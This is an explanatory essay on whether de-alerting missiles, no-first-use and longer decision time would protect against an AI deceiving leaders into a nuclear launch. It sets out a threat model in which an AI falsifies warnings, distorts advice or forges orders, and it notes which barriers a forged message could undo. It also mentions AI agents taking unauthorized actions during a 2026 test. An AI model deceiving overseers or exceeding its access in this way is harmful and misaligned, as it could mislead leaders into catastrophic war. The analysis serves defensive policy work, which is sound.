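# De-alerting, No First Use and Longer Decision Time as Defenses Against an AI-Induced Nuclear Launch

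## How a warning becomes a nuclear launch, and where an AI could interfere

De-alerting, no first use and longer decision time are proposals for making a mistaken nuclear war less likely. De-alerting is a reversible physical or procedural change that lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon without removing it from the force. A no-first-use pledge commits a state not to use nuclear weapons unless the other side has used them first. Decision time is the interval between a leader receiving a warning and the last moment at which an order would still take effect as planned. For decades reformers have looked for ways to lengthen it, mostly to guard against faulty equipment and human error. An artificial intelligence (AI) that tried to convince a leader that an attack was under way would pose a different problem, because it could maintain the deception and adapt it while people checked.

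The United States and Russia keep many of their missiles on high alert, ready to launch within minutes of an order, and all these proposals respond to that practice. Critics call it hair-trigger alert, a label its defenders reject. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American and the rest British or French.

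Neither government publishes its share of the warheads on alert. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 silo missiles with one warhead each and about 970 warheads on submarines. Only some of the submarines are in position to fire at any moment. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using data from about 2021, lists four or five of twelve operational boats as on constant "hard alert". If that proportion still holds, about 700 to 800 American warheads are on alert. Most of the other warheads on alert would be Russian. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists about 892 deployed warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 704 on its submarines, and reports that its silo and submarine missiles remain ready to launch within minutes.

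### From first detection to launch

The exact timings are secret, so the minutes below are approximate and come from public reconstructions. A land-based missile from Russia takes about 25 to 30 minutes to reach the United States. American satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within about a minute of ignition. Crews at the warning centre in Colorado then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. Ground radars detect the warheads perhaps ten minutes into the flight, once they have climbed above the horizon. The rule that both kinds of sensor must confirm an attack report is called dual phenomenology, because infrared satellites and radars depend on different physics.

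Officers meanwhile open a secure conference with the president, who alone can order American nuclear use. They describe the attack, the options for retaliation and how soon some of those options will expire. To order a strike, the president chooses an option and reads out an identifying code. A command centre then sends the launch crews a short encrypted order, which they check against codes they already hold before turning their keys. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* (2014), missiles on hair-trigger alert can be airborne in as few as ten minutes.

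If detection and confirmation take ten minutes, and the order and launch take five to ten more, a president facing a 30-minute missile flight has about ten minutes to decide, or fewer if the conference takes time to assemble. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives in about 15 minutes. Radar confirms the attack sooner because the flight is shorter, but there is still barely enough time for the full sequence.

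Moscow has even less time in the worst case. American submarines can fire from waters much closer to Russia than Montana's missile silos are, and Russia's thinner satellite coverage makes it rely more on radars, which detect an attack later. Its launch procedure also differs. According to Kristensen and colleagues, an order from President Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, the only other two people thought to hold the briefcases that authorize nuclear use. Russia's published 2024 doctrine lists the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. The first is the receipt of "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, which can be met before any warhead lands.

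### Why a leader might fire before the first explosion

Tactical warning is a report that an attack is already under way. A leader who receives it can launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report the attack but before the warheads arrive (US officials prefer the phrase "launch under attack"). The alternative, called ride-out, is to wait for confirmed nuclear detonations before deciding whether to retaliate.

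Submarines at sea make ride-out feasible because an attacker cannot reliably find them. Together with mobile land missiles, they make up most of a second-strike force, the weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Silos make ride-out harder because they cannot move, their locations are known, and an accurate warhead would probably destroy the missile inside. American silos lie in three fields around bases in Wyoming, North Dakota and Montana. Kristensen and colleagues report that five launch control centres run each squadron of 50 silos, for a total of 45 centres across the land-based force. A counterforce attack, one aimed at an adversary's nuclear weapons and their command system, would target both the silos and the control centres.

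The Union of Concerned Scientists traces high alert to this weakness. Cold War planners feared that a surprise Soviet strike would destroy the US ability to retaliate, so they kept the vulnerable missiles ready to launch before they could be hit. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* defends the posture, arguing that if the missiles can launch promptly, no attacker can count on destroying them, so an attack would serve no purpose.

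The vulnerability of command posts may matter more than that of silos. The 400 silo missiles carry under a third of the warheads the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles. Losing the president, the senior commanders and their communications could delay or prevent the use of all the surviving weapons, and a submarine-launched missile could reach Washington in half the time a land-based one would take. A leader who waits to be certain of an attack therefore risks losing the ability to order a response.

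An AI trying to provoke a launch would benefit from this pressure without having to create it. In a fabricated attack, the warning or intelligence system reports an attack that is not happening. Under launch on warning, a leader would have to believe the report only until the deadline for launching silo-based missiles before they could be destroyed. If the leader were committed to riding out an attack before retaliating, the AI would also have to fake the explosions.

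Strategic warning consists of signs that an adversary is preparing an attack, such as submarines leaving port in unusual numbers or leaders moving to shelters, and it may come days ahead. It also affects how people interpret a later alarm. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov discounted a satellite report of five American missiles partly because an attack with only five seemed unlikely. That was a transient false alarm, an error that ordinary checking removes. In a sustained deception, the agent behind it watches the checking and adjusts, and it might supply context beforehand that makes the later alarm believable.

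### Warning, advice and order

An AI could interfere with the warning of an attack, the advice a leader receives about it, or the launch order and the apparent identity of its sender.

Corrupting the warning means making the sensors' reports, or the software that combines them, show missiles that do not exist. The false satellite and radar data would have to agree with each other and stay plausible for many minutes as the imaginary warheads moved along their paths. False strategic warning, meaning false signs that an adversary is preparing to attack, does not have to match a missile's flight in this way, and much of the information behind it comes from outside the specialised sensors.

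An AI could more easily distort the advice a president receives than the sensor data behind it. Presidents don't study the raw data. Someone condenses them into a few statements about the number of missiles, the crews' confidence, the attacker's likely intention and the minutes remaining. Distorting any of these could change the president's decision, even without a false report of missiles. For example, a real but limited strike might be presented as the start of a general one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 roundtable where more than 60 specialists discussed such uses of AI. They considered AI in weapons research among the less risky uses, but thought AI in decision support could present extreme risks. One panelist saw value in delay itself, because slow human communication between rival governments gives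 a crisis time to cool.

Based on public information, the order looks like the hardest of these to corrupt, because crews act only on a message whose codes match their own. The president, in turn, has to trust that the people speaking on the conference are the officers they claim to be. Longer decision time, one of the main reforms, would not protect against a forged order, because the leader would have no decision to make. A missile that physically cannot launch for hours would give someone a chance to notice the forgery.

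Each of these kinds of interference could come from an AI inside the system or from one outside it. An inside AI is one the government has installed, for example to combine sensor data or draft the briefing. It doesn't need to break in, and the staff already rely on it. Its false output might come from flawed training, an adversary's tampering or an objective of its own that nobody intended. An outside AI has to penetrate a network, or else influence people and manipulate public information without entering one. Isolated networks and strong codes mainly protect against an outside AI, while keeping AI out of warning and advice mainly protects against an inside one.

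It is hard to establish how much AI is already used in nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda think it is clear that machine learning now contributes to many of them, and they report the common assumption that it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not for targeting, launch authority or crisis advice. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. The two accounts are compatible if "directly" excludes these supporting uses, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking.

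Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about the systems around nuclear command and communications. The Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and far more ordinary sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools feed into them or could. A language model that helps an analyst summarise routine reporting is not formally part of the nuclear system, but it becomes part of it in practice if its summary shapes a later assessment of what a rival is preparing, and senior leaders may not know that the model was involved.

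### Could an AI induce a launch at all?

An AI could lead to a nuclear launch without controlling any weapons, by corrupting the information leaders act on. Some of that information now passes through AI or can be attacked by it, and high alert lets leaders act before the truth emerges. Shanahan describes adversaries using fabricated audio or video of leaders in a crisis, and language models producing tailored falsehoods that distort strategic warning indicators or even internal military communications. A version of this concern predates today's models. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that a working group convened by RAND, a US research institute, was concerned that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants fed with wrong information.

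*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the contrary case, mainly on political grounds. It argues that people who reach the top of a state are confident in their own judgement, and would neither hand the gravest decision of their lives to a machine nor follow its advice against their own view. Autocrats would be even less willing. The commentary also gives technical and legal reasons. A system fit to make nuclear decisions would have to resist opponents who manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult, and it would have no nuclear wars to learn from. A US statute for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. The commentary also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, which found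 none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about the risk of delegating launch decisions to AI, but much less so about the risk of deception. It makes the King's College London simulations that prompted the article, in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, much less worrying, because hardly anyone proposes to let a model choose. But a president who would never obey a machine still learns of incoming missiles only through machines. The commentator partly concedes this, listing miscalculation among the ways AI makes a human-started nuclear war more likely and noting that AI-made fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. If AI systems are easy to fool through their inputs, that is as much a reason to distrust one that screens sensor data as to keep them from launch authority. The article's "decision window" of 15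 to 30 minutes is also closer to the missile's whole flight time than to the time a president would have to decide.

Part of the objection still holds. A self-confident leader may refuse to believe a flawless-looking warning because the attack makes no political sense, and no deceiver can be sure of overcoming that disbelief.

In May 2025, RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team judged a nuclear war started by AI to be cataclysmic but thought humanity would probably survive it. To cause extinction by any means, an AI would need the objective of extinction, control of key physical systems such as those that launch weapons, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. Inducing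 a single launch would require much less, because the AI could deceive the people who already control the weapons and might have to hide the deception for less than an hour. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions on real computer systems, notably when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, but this does not show that any AI has access to military networks.

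Governments have made promises about AI in nuclear command, mainly about who gives the launch order. The UN General Assembly has also adopted a first resolution on the risks. Commitments on warning and advice have been weaker. Shanahan notes that in 2022 France, Britain and the United States undertook to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" seems to cover both warning and advice. The State Department put the same language into its draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

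## The case for taking missiles off alert, and the methods for doing it

De-alerting would make missiles take hours or days to launch, while promises about human control leave them as ready to fire as before. Later advocates have mostly built on the case that Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) made in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*. Bruce Blair had served in Strategic Air Command, which ran the US land-based missiles during the Cold War. Feiveson and von Hippel worked on nuclear arms policy at Princeton University.

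### Why advocates fear a mistake more than an attack

The three wrote that the United States and Russia each sought to deter a surprise attack by being able to hit the full range of the attacker's military targets in return, including every nuclear installation. That meant striking thousands of targets across a continent, nearly as large a task as a first strike, and a force that had already lost its silos and headquarters could not do it. Both sides therefore planned to launch on warning. The three counted more than 5,000 warheads that the two countries could fire at each other within half an hour.

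Blair and colleagues thought a surprise attack was a remote possibility and a mistaken or unauthorized launch was a much more immediate danger. Much of their evidence came from Russia's decay after the Soviet collapse. Only a third of its modern warning radars worked, and at least two of the nine positions for its warning satellites were empty. Utilities had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and control equipment sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. Russia also had more reason than the United States to fire early, because it usually kept only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and most of its mobile missiles in garages. Its procedures, which a Norwegian research rocket had set in motion in 1995, allowed less than 15 minutes to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order.

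They proposed making it physically impossible to launch missiles quickly. If both sides needed hours to launch, neither could mount a sudden first strike, and neither would have a reason to launch on warning. Leaders would have to wait out any alarm before responding.

The authors wanted the United States to move first. It would put the warheads of its 50 MX missiles (ten on each) into storage, disable about 500 Minuteman III missiles with their safety switches, and keep its submarines at least 24 hours from readiness. Up to 576 warheads, each able to destroy the heart of a large city, would remain on six submarines that Russia could not find. The authors believed Russia would then follow. They accepted that generals on both sides might insist on keeping perhaps hundreds of warheads each on alert until Britain, France and China joined in. Until then, a smaller mistaken launch would still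 be possible.

Blair and colleagues did not calculate the probability of either a mistaken launch or a surprise attack, and their evidence describes the Russia of the 1990s. Bailey and Barish disputed that evidence at the time in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. They cited Russian generals who denied that their command system was failing. They also cited General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, who had visited Russian storage sites and called security there "excellent". But in 2002, after he retired, Habiger said that more weapons should come off alert to give leaders more time to decide.

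Habiger's later remark appears in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), which also gives a reason to distrust low official estimates of the danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000. Its engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. The comparison shows how wrong confident managers can be, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the chance of a nuclear launch.

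The mechanical part of the 1997 argument doesn't depend on such an estimate. If a missile takes hours to prepare, nobody can launch it in response to a warning that will prove true or false within 30 minutes.

### Later versions of the argument

In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) called the reasoning behind high alert circular, since each side keeps forces on alert because the other does. They then considered a case in which Russia and the United States took every strategic weapon off alert and one secretly prepared a surprise attack, aiming two warheads at each of the other's silos. On average, 37 Russian or 88 American silo-based warheads would survive. Using a Pentagon computer model, they estimated that 37 Russian warheads of 300 kilotons each could cause more than 115 million casualties in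 American cities. They concluded that a surprise attack would still be suicidal.

The estimate counts surviving warheads, but retaliation would require surviving commanders and communications too. It also assumes that threatening cities is enough to deter an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie acknowledge that their opponents want the additional ability to destroy an enemy's remaining forces quickly if deterrence fails. The case for de-alerting is much weaker for anyone who thinks nuclear forces need that ability.

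Their plan is gradual. In the first stage, the United States would de-alert two thirds of its Minuteman missiles and Russia all its older SS-19s, and inspectors would confirm that the warheads had gone into central storage. American missiles on alert would fall from 446 to 185, and Russian missiles from 159 to 127. About 660 American and 700 Russian warheads would still be on alert, because many missiles carry several. A treaty would come only at the end, after both militaries had practised checking each other.

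The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2016 proposal covers only silo missiles, because nobody has to fire a submarine's missiles early to save them from destruction. The group wants the United States to act without waiting for Russia and to remove launch-on-warning options from its war plans. The missiles would then stay off alert during a crisis, when the group thinks a mistaken launch is most likely. This is also its response to the fear of a re-alerting race, in which two de-alerted states rush to restore readiness. The group's *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) adds that the reasons for accepting the risk in the 1960s no longer hold. Land-based missiles were then more accurate than submarine missiles and carried more powerful warheads, but submarine missiles are now at least comparable in accuracy.

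By 2008, some advocates had begun to worry about deliberate interference as well as accidents. That year, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair warned that thousands of weapons would launch on receiving "a short sequence of simple computer signals". He doubted that the rule requiring two people to act together was still an adequate safeguard in an age of information warfare.

A commission convened in 2015 by Global Zero, a campaign to eliminate nuclear weapons, took up the same concern. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, chaired it. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes the commission's finding that both sides' launch procedures are "pre-scripted, driven by checklists, and enacted by rote" to prevent panic. The commission admitted that it could not fully assess the danger from cyberattack, and cited this as a reason to keep missiles off alert at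 all times. It argued that doing so would also reduce risks "that have not yet been imagined".

That reasoning applies to a deceptive AI more readily than the 1997 argument does, because it holds even if no one knows how the interference would work. But it assumes that the interference cannot remove the barrier between an order and a launch.

### What each method changes, and how long it takes to undo

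Advocates have proposed about ten ways to slow a launch. The critics' estimates below come from Bailey and Barish, and the advocates' estimates come from Blair, his 1997 co-authors and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Method | Who must undo it | Advocates' reversal time | Critics' reversal time | Can another country see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safing: a switch in each silo breaks the ignition circuit | Two maintenance workers and two guards at each silo | Half a day to two days for 450 missiles | Hours | Hardly; the switch is underground |
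| Silo lid blocked, or its opening mechanism disabled | A crew with heavy equipment at each silo | "Relatively long"; no figure | Quick; no figure | Advocates say yes; critics call the checks cheap but ineffective |
| Guidance battery taken out of a silo missile | A crew at each silo, with the battery | No figure | Hours | Critics say virtually impossible |
| Flat cover in place of the nose cone | Presumably a crew at each silo, with the lid open | No figure | Not assessed | Not stated; an open lid would be visible |
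| Warheads stored near their missiles | Warhead handlers and guards at each missile | Days to weeks | At least as long as removal took | Yes, with inspections; critics fear hidden spares |
| Warheads stored in central depots | The same, plus transport from the depot | Weeks to months | At least as long as removal took | Yes, with inspections; critics fear hidden spares |
| Submarine on modified alert, with launch tubes not yet prepared | The submarine's own crew | About 18 hours in 1997; at least 24 proposed | Some delay; no figure | No |
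| Submarine missiles lacking guidance sets or launch electronics | The crew if the parts are aboard; otherwise a port or supply ship | About 24 hours for the launch electronics | Insignificant if the parts are aboard | Hardly |
| Submarine kept out of range | The crew, by sailing closer | Days | Not assessed | Not while it is at sea |
| Mobile launcher or its garage disabled | A maintenance crew, probably at the garrison | At least a few hours | Not assessed | Less easily than a silo |
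| Target coordinates removed | The launch crew, at a console | Seconds | Minutes or less | No |

The safety switch is the easiest method to adopt, since every Minuteman silo already has one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) explains how it works. Maintenance workers turn the switch with a key when they enter a silo's underground equipment room, to prevent a launch while they are inside. Turning the switch opens the circuit that a launch command would use to ignite the first-stage motor. Launch officers several miles away can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it.

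To put the missile back on alert, a team has to drive to the silo, prove its identity to the local launch centre over a dedicated telephone line and receive the combination for the entry hatch. The team then waits an hour for the hatch's security plug to open, climbs down and resets the switch. The officers on duty then verify a test of the missile and its security system.

Blair estimated how long this would take across the whole force, which then had 450 missiles in groups of ten. He assumed two teams for each group, or 90 teams. With four people in each team, that is 360 people. Each team would need an hour to prepare and travel, an hour and a half at each silo, and about nine minutes to drive to the next. The first missiles would be ready after two and a half hours, and a team responsible for five silos would finish in just over nine hours (1 + (5 × 1.5) + (4 × 0.15)). The Union of Concerned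 Scientists puts the total time at less than 12 hours.

Other estimates are longer. US Strategic Command said in 1994 that changing the alert status of 580 missiles would take about four days, and an official history records that crews needed no more than two days to safe 450 missiles in 1991. The number of available teams probably explains much of the difference.

Bailey and Barish object that a government could reverse safing "within hours", which is close to Blair's own figure, but they dispute the value of that delay. They think it is too short and too hard to verify to reassure an adversary, and too long to save the silo missiles in a surprise attack. They add that one side might have backup launch systems unknown to the other, and that missiles may fail when crews restore power to them.

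Blocking the silo lids is easier for another country to see. On some Russian silos, only a large crane could tilt the lid open if the device that supplies high-pressure gas to its hinge were removed. Bailey and Barish reply that a government could defeat any such obstacle quickly, most simply with explosives. Neither side says how long this would take. Blasting the silos open would save hours, but the government would still have to send people and equipment to each one.

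Russian experts were considering the lids, the guidance batteries and the flat nose covers in 1997 because, they said, Russia had too little space to store large numbers of warheads. A missile without its battery could not guide itself in flight. The flat cover would shelter the warheads but prevent the missile from flying. Blair and colleagues don't say how long either would take to reverse, so they are hard to compare with the switch.

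Removing the warheads causes the longest delay. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, estimated that rearming a single missile would take hours to days, and rearming tens or hundreds would take weeks to months. Inspectors could check a sample of missiles under START I, the arms treaty then in force. Edenburn and Trost, in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, found that monitoring the silo doors could confirm that nobody had put the warheads back, and that other methods might do this more cheaply and effectively than inspectors and satellites. Karas saw little use in also watching the storage sites, since a government could bring spare warheads from somewhere else.

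A large stockpile of warheads stored in a handful of depots would also be vulnerable, because an adversary that had hidden a few weapons and kept them ready could destroy it. Blair therefore proposed an intermediate step in which 225 silos would hold unarmed missiles and 225 neighbouring silos would hold their warheads. Submarines would likewise store warheads in launch tubes next to those holding the unarmed missiles. He would have moved warheads to central depots only after every major nuclear power had joined and inspectors could account for each weapon.

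Submarines are much harder to check. In 1997 about half the American missile submarines at sea were travelling to their launch stations on modified alert. Their crews needed around 18 hours for tasks such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues suggested keeping most boats in that condition, or removing the missiles' guidance sets and storing them on board. Russian crews could not remove theirs, because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel. In 2008 Blair proposed leaving off the "inverters", electronic devices that crews fit to Trident launch tubes for a patrol.

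Bailey and Barish see a dilemma in where to keep the missing parts. The crew can soon put back parts that are on board, but if the parts are ashore, the submarine has to surface or enter port, where an enemy can find it. This is a real problem for a state that wants to prove its restraint to a rival. It matters less to one that only wants to slow its own launch, because keeping the parts aboard a hidden submarine still imposes the 18-hour delay. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, Britain announced in 1998 that the missiles on its patrolling submarine were at several days' notice to fire, though outsiders cannot easily confirm this.

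Russia's truck-mounted missiles can fire from inside their garages through sliding roofs. Blair and colleagues suggested altering the garages or disabling the launchers in ways that would take at least a few hours to reverse. Verifying this would be difficult because revealing a mobile missile's location to inspectors removes much of its protection. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* reached a similar conclusion about every kind of launcher. Silo missiles are the easiest to verify because their locations are already known. Mobile missiles are harder, and submarines may be impossible to monitor without endangering them.

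### Physical and software barriers against an AI

A state that mainly wants to reassure its rival will prefer methods the rival can see. Protection against a deceptive AI depends more on whether a message or software can undo the barrier to launch.

Removing target coordinates is the clearest example of a weak barrier. A crew can reload them from a console in seconds or minutes, so the same forged message could order the crew to restore the targets and then to launch. A switch inside a launch control centre has a similar weakness, because two officers who already act on encrypted messages could reset it without leaving their post. Bailey and Barish group such switches with those on the missiles, since both take hours at most to reverse, but a switch in the silo is a much stronger barrier against an AI because resetting it requires four more people and a drive.

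With the silo switch in the safe position, a perfect forgery of the president's order would have no immediate effect, even if the launch crew believed it and turned their keys. An AI could try to forge a second order sending maintenance teams to the silos, but it could not shorten the drive or the hour's wait at the hatch. During that time, hundreds of people would be on the move, many with telephones and radios, and any of them could question the order.

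The figure of 360 people is for the whole force, but one team can restore a single missile in about two and a half hours. An AI that wanted to start a war might need only a few missiles, so the time to restore the first missile matters more than the time to restore the whole force. Removing the warheads gives better protection by this measure, though Karas's lower estimate for restoring a single missile is still only hours.

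Two and a half hours is still about five times the flight time of a missile from Russia, so a president who received a false report of an attack could not launch the safed missiles before the supposed warheads were due to land. Any physical delay longer than half an hour has this effect. Extra hours help mainly against a forged order or a deception that lasts for days.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' proposal leaves the submarines ready, so a deceived president could still order a launch, and their missiles could leave within about 15 minutes. A president could wait because the submarines would survive an attack, but one who expects to be dead or cut off in ten minutes may not. The 1997 proposal handles this better because it also puts the submarines at least 24 hours from launch.

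Those hours may also provide less protection at sea than on land. A maintenance team in Montana can check the news, while a submerged crew receives short messages over slow radio links and has few independent ways to check whether the crisis they describe is real. If a false order to prepare for launch reached the submarine, the crew could work for the whole 18 hours without learning that it was false. Headquarters might notice and correct the error in that time, if its own communications still worked.

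Remote monitoring carries a different risk because it creates new data that an AI might falsify. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would show, through an encrypted satellite link, that nobody had put a removed component back. Such seals would make de-alerting easier to trust, but an AI able to falsify their signals could make a peaceful country appear to be preparing its missiles. Physical inspection is slower but harder to corrupt in this way.

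Barriers at the silos do not protect against false strategic warning. A president deceived over several days might order the missiles back on alert, and the teams at the silos would have no reason to refuse a genuine order. To prevent this, the Union of Concerned Scientists proposes removing launch on warning from the war plans, so that a crisis would give no reason to re-alert the missiles. A president could reverse that decision too, though Blair estimated that returning to the former procedures would take many days.

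## The case for keeping missiles ready to launch

A central argument for high alert is that a president who puts de-alerted missiles back on alert in a crisis may frighten the rival into attacking. Bailey and Barish argued in 1998 that de-alerting would be "extremely de-stabilizing", mainly because it would give an opponent more to gain from striking first.

### How readiness protects a missile

Bailey and Barish describe alert as one of several ways to protect a weapon from attack. It is the main one for a silo missile, which can't be hidden or moved, because an attacker gains nothing by hitting a silo whose missile has already launched. They thought Russia's newest missile might be accurate enough to destroy an American silo with one warhead. Readiness also matters after a first attack, since a second could destroy surviving missiles that were slow to launch.

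They extend this argument to submarines. A submarine at sea that needed hours to get ready would survive an attack, but the attack could cripple the leaders who would order it to fire before it was ready. The American command system supports a force on alert, so they think the government would have to redesign it to get orders reliably to slower submarines. Crews who seldom practised going to full readiness would also make more mistakes.

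Defenders of alert fear that weapons taken off alert would be easier to destroy and so more attractive to attack, and bombers illustrate this concern. In 1962 about half of the US strategic bomber force stood on ground alert, loaded and ready for take-off. By 1998 about a hundred nuclear-capable bombers sat at a handful of bases, with their weapons in storage. Bailey and Barish wrote that bombers that cannot take off quickly are the least survivable part of the force, and an attractive target because a few warheads could destroy them all. No one attacked the bombers after they came off alert in 1991, but the missiles and submarines stayed ready, so we can't infer from this what would happen if the whole force came off alert.

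A related argument supports having many silos but not keeping their missiles on alert. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine that without the land-based missiles an adversary could concentrate on a small number of bomber and submarine bases. An attacker would have to use warheads on the silos whether or not their missiles could launch within minutes.

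Bailey and Barish also deny that alert is as dangerous as reformers claim. They note that some observers thought the Russian system worked as it should after the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, because it detected the launch and the leadership raised readiness in case it was an attack. They add that no one person can fire a nuclear weapon. Brown and Lewis report in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that US Strategic Command similarly objects to the term "hair trigger" because it "ignores the safeguards, deliberate actions, and procedures" involved, and prefers "day-to-day" alert. To address any weaknesses in Russia's command system, Bailey and Barish propose exchanges between officers, notice of satellite launches and a direct line between senior commanders.

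The safeguards they describe protect well against a launch that nobody ordered, but much less against a valid order that a president gives because of a false warning. A successful AI deception might lead to such an order. Vladimir Dvorkin, one of the Russian generals whose assurances Bailey and Barish cited, later joined James Cartwright in urging both countries to end launch on warning. Common Dreams' *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk* quotes their view that the short deadlines made the possibility of "ill-considered decisions very real".

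### What could go wrong once missiles are off alert

If both sides had de-alerted, a state planning an attack could cheat by hiding some weapons, secretly keeping others on alert, or finding a way to re-alert its missiles faster than its rival. It could then destroy the rival's missiles before they were ready to fire. Bailey and Barish thought the temptation to do so would be greatest in a crisis, when an opponent might fear that the United States was about to re-alert. American leaders might hesitate to re-alert because it could look like preparation for war, and the delay would leave their missiles exposed for longer. Senator Bob Smith, whom they quote, concluded that de-alerting "should be considered a permanent act of disarmament".

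A de-alerted force that never practises re-alerting will do it slowly and badly in a crisis, and Bailey and Barish add that governments tend to cut the budget for such practice in peacetime. But frequent practice makes the force faster, which gives the rival a reason to speed up too, and it can look like preparation for an attack. Exercises also carry physical risks, because crews have to handle and move weapons and may neglect safety and security when under pressure to be quick.

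Advance notice would make exercises less alarming, as it already does for missile tests, though a state could still use an announced exercise as cover. The paradox also matters less to a state that doesn't intend to re-alert in a crisis, because it only needs to restore its missiles eventually.

Storing warheads away from their missiles creates further risks. A separated warhead is small, and easier to steal or sabotage than one on a missile in a silo. Spreading warheads out would prevent an attacker from destroying them in a few depots, but it would make them much harder to guard. Bailey and Barish report that Russia opposed removing warheads because of these problems and the cost. They also warn that storing parts separately might require new safety tests or even a redesign, because engineers designed the weapons to be safe under specified conditions. These are good objections to removing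 warheads, but they don't apply to a switch that leaves the warhead in place.

### The re-alerting race as a game

The re-alerting race resembles a game in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two de-alerted states, A and B, are in a crisis. Each can wait, or it can rush to re-alert and then strike. For illustration, say a state loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if it is struck first, and 20 if it strikes first, because some of the victim's weapons survive and retaliate. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first, so its average loss is 60. A's result comes first in each cell.

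| | B waits | B re-alerts and strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A re-alerts and strikes** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Neither state wants a war. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, since peace is better than losing 20. If A is sure that B will strike, A should rush, because losing 60 on average is better than losing 100. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both states wait and one in which both rush, and the states can go from peace to war only because each fears that the other will strike.

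How much fear it takes depends on the retaliation each expects. Let *R* be the cost of striking first, and *p* the probability A gives to B striking. Waiting costs A 100*p* on average. Rushing costs *R* if B waits and (100 + *R*)/2 if B rushes, so its average cost is *R*(1 − *p*) + *p*(100 + *R*)/2. Rushing becomes the cheaper choice when

*p* > 2*R* / (100 + *R*).

If *R*, the harm from retaliation, is 20, A should strike once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If *R* is only 5, a chance of about 10% is enough. If *R* is 90, A would have to be about 95% sure.

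Striking first is therefore attractive mainly when a state expects little retaliation and thinks its rival is likely to strike. In the defenders' scenario, hidden or faster missiles reduce the expected retaliation, and visible re-alerting looks like preparation for an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that dozens of silo warheads would survive a surprise attack, which suggests a high *R*, provided someone could still order their use.

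The table also leaves out the option of re-alerting without striking. If both states did that, they would return to today's high alert. The most dangerous period is when one state is ready and the other isn't, and the danger grows if one can finish re-alerting much sooner than the other.

Defenders of high alert and advocates of de-alerting both want *R* to be high. Alert missiles make retaliation severe if leaders fire them in time, whereas hidden submarines do so without requiring anyone to act within minutes.

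### What the American posture reviews concluded

Two presidents promised as candidates to lower alert rates, then kept the missiles on alert in office. Brown and Lewis recount that George W. Bush said in 2000 that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". His administration's 2002 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, concluded that US forces weren't on hair-trigger alert. Barack Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia to take both countries' ballistic missiles off hair-trigger alert.

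The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered keeping fewer land-based missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea. It found that such steps "could reduce crisis stability" by giving an adversary a reason to attack before re-alerting was complete. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. The finding matches the argument for keeping missiles ready to launch, but "could" doesn't indicate how likely such an attack would be.

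In 1998 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called de-alerting "unwise in the extreme." It argued that changing American forces would not address reformers' main worry at the time, which was the condition of Russia's forces.

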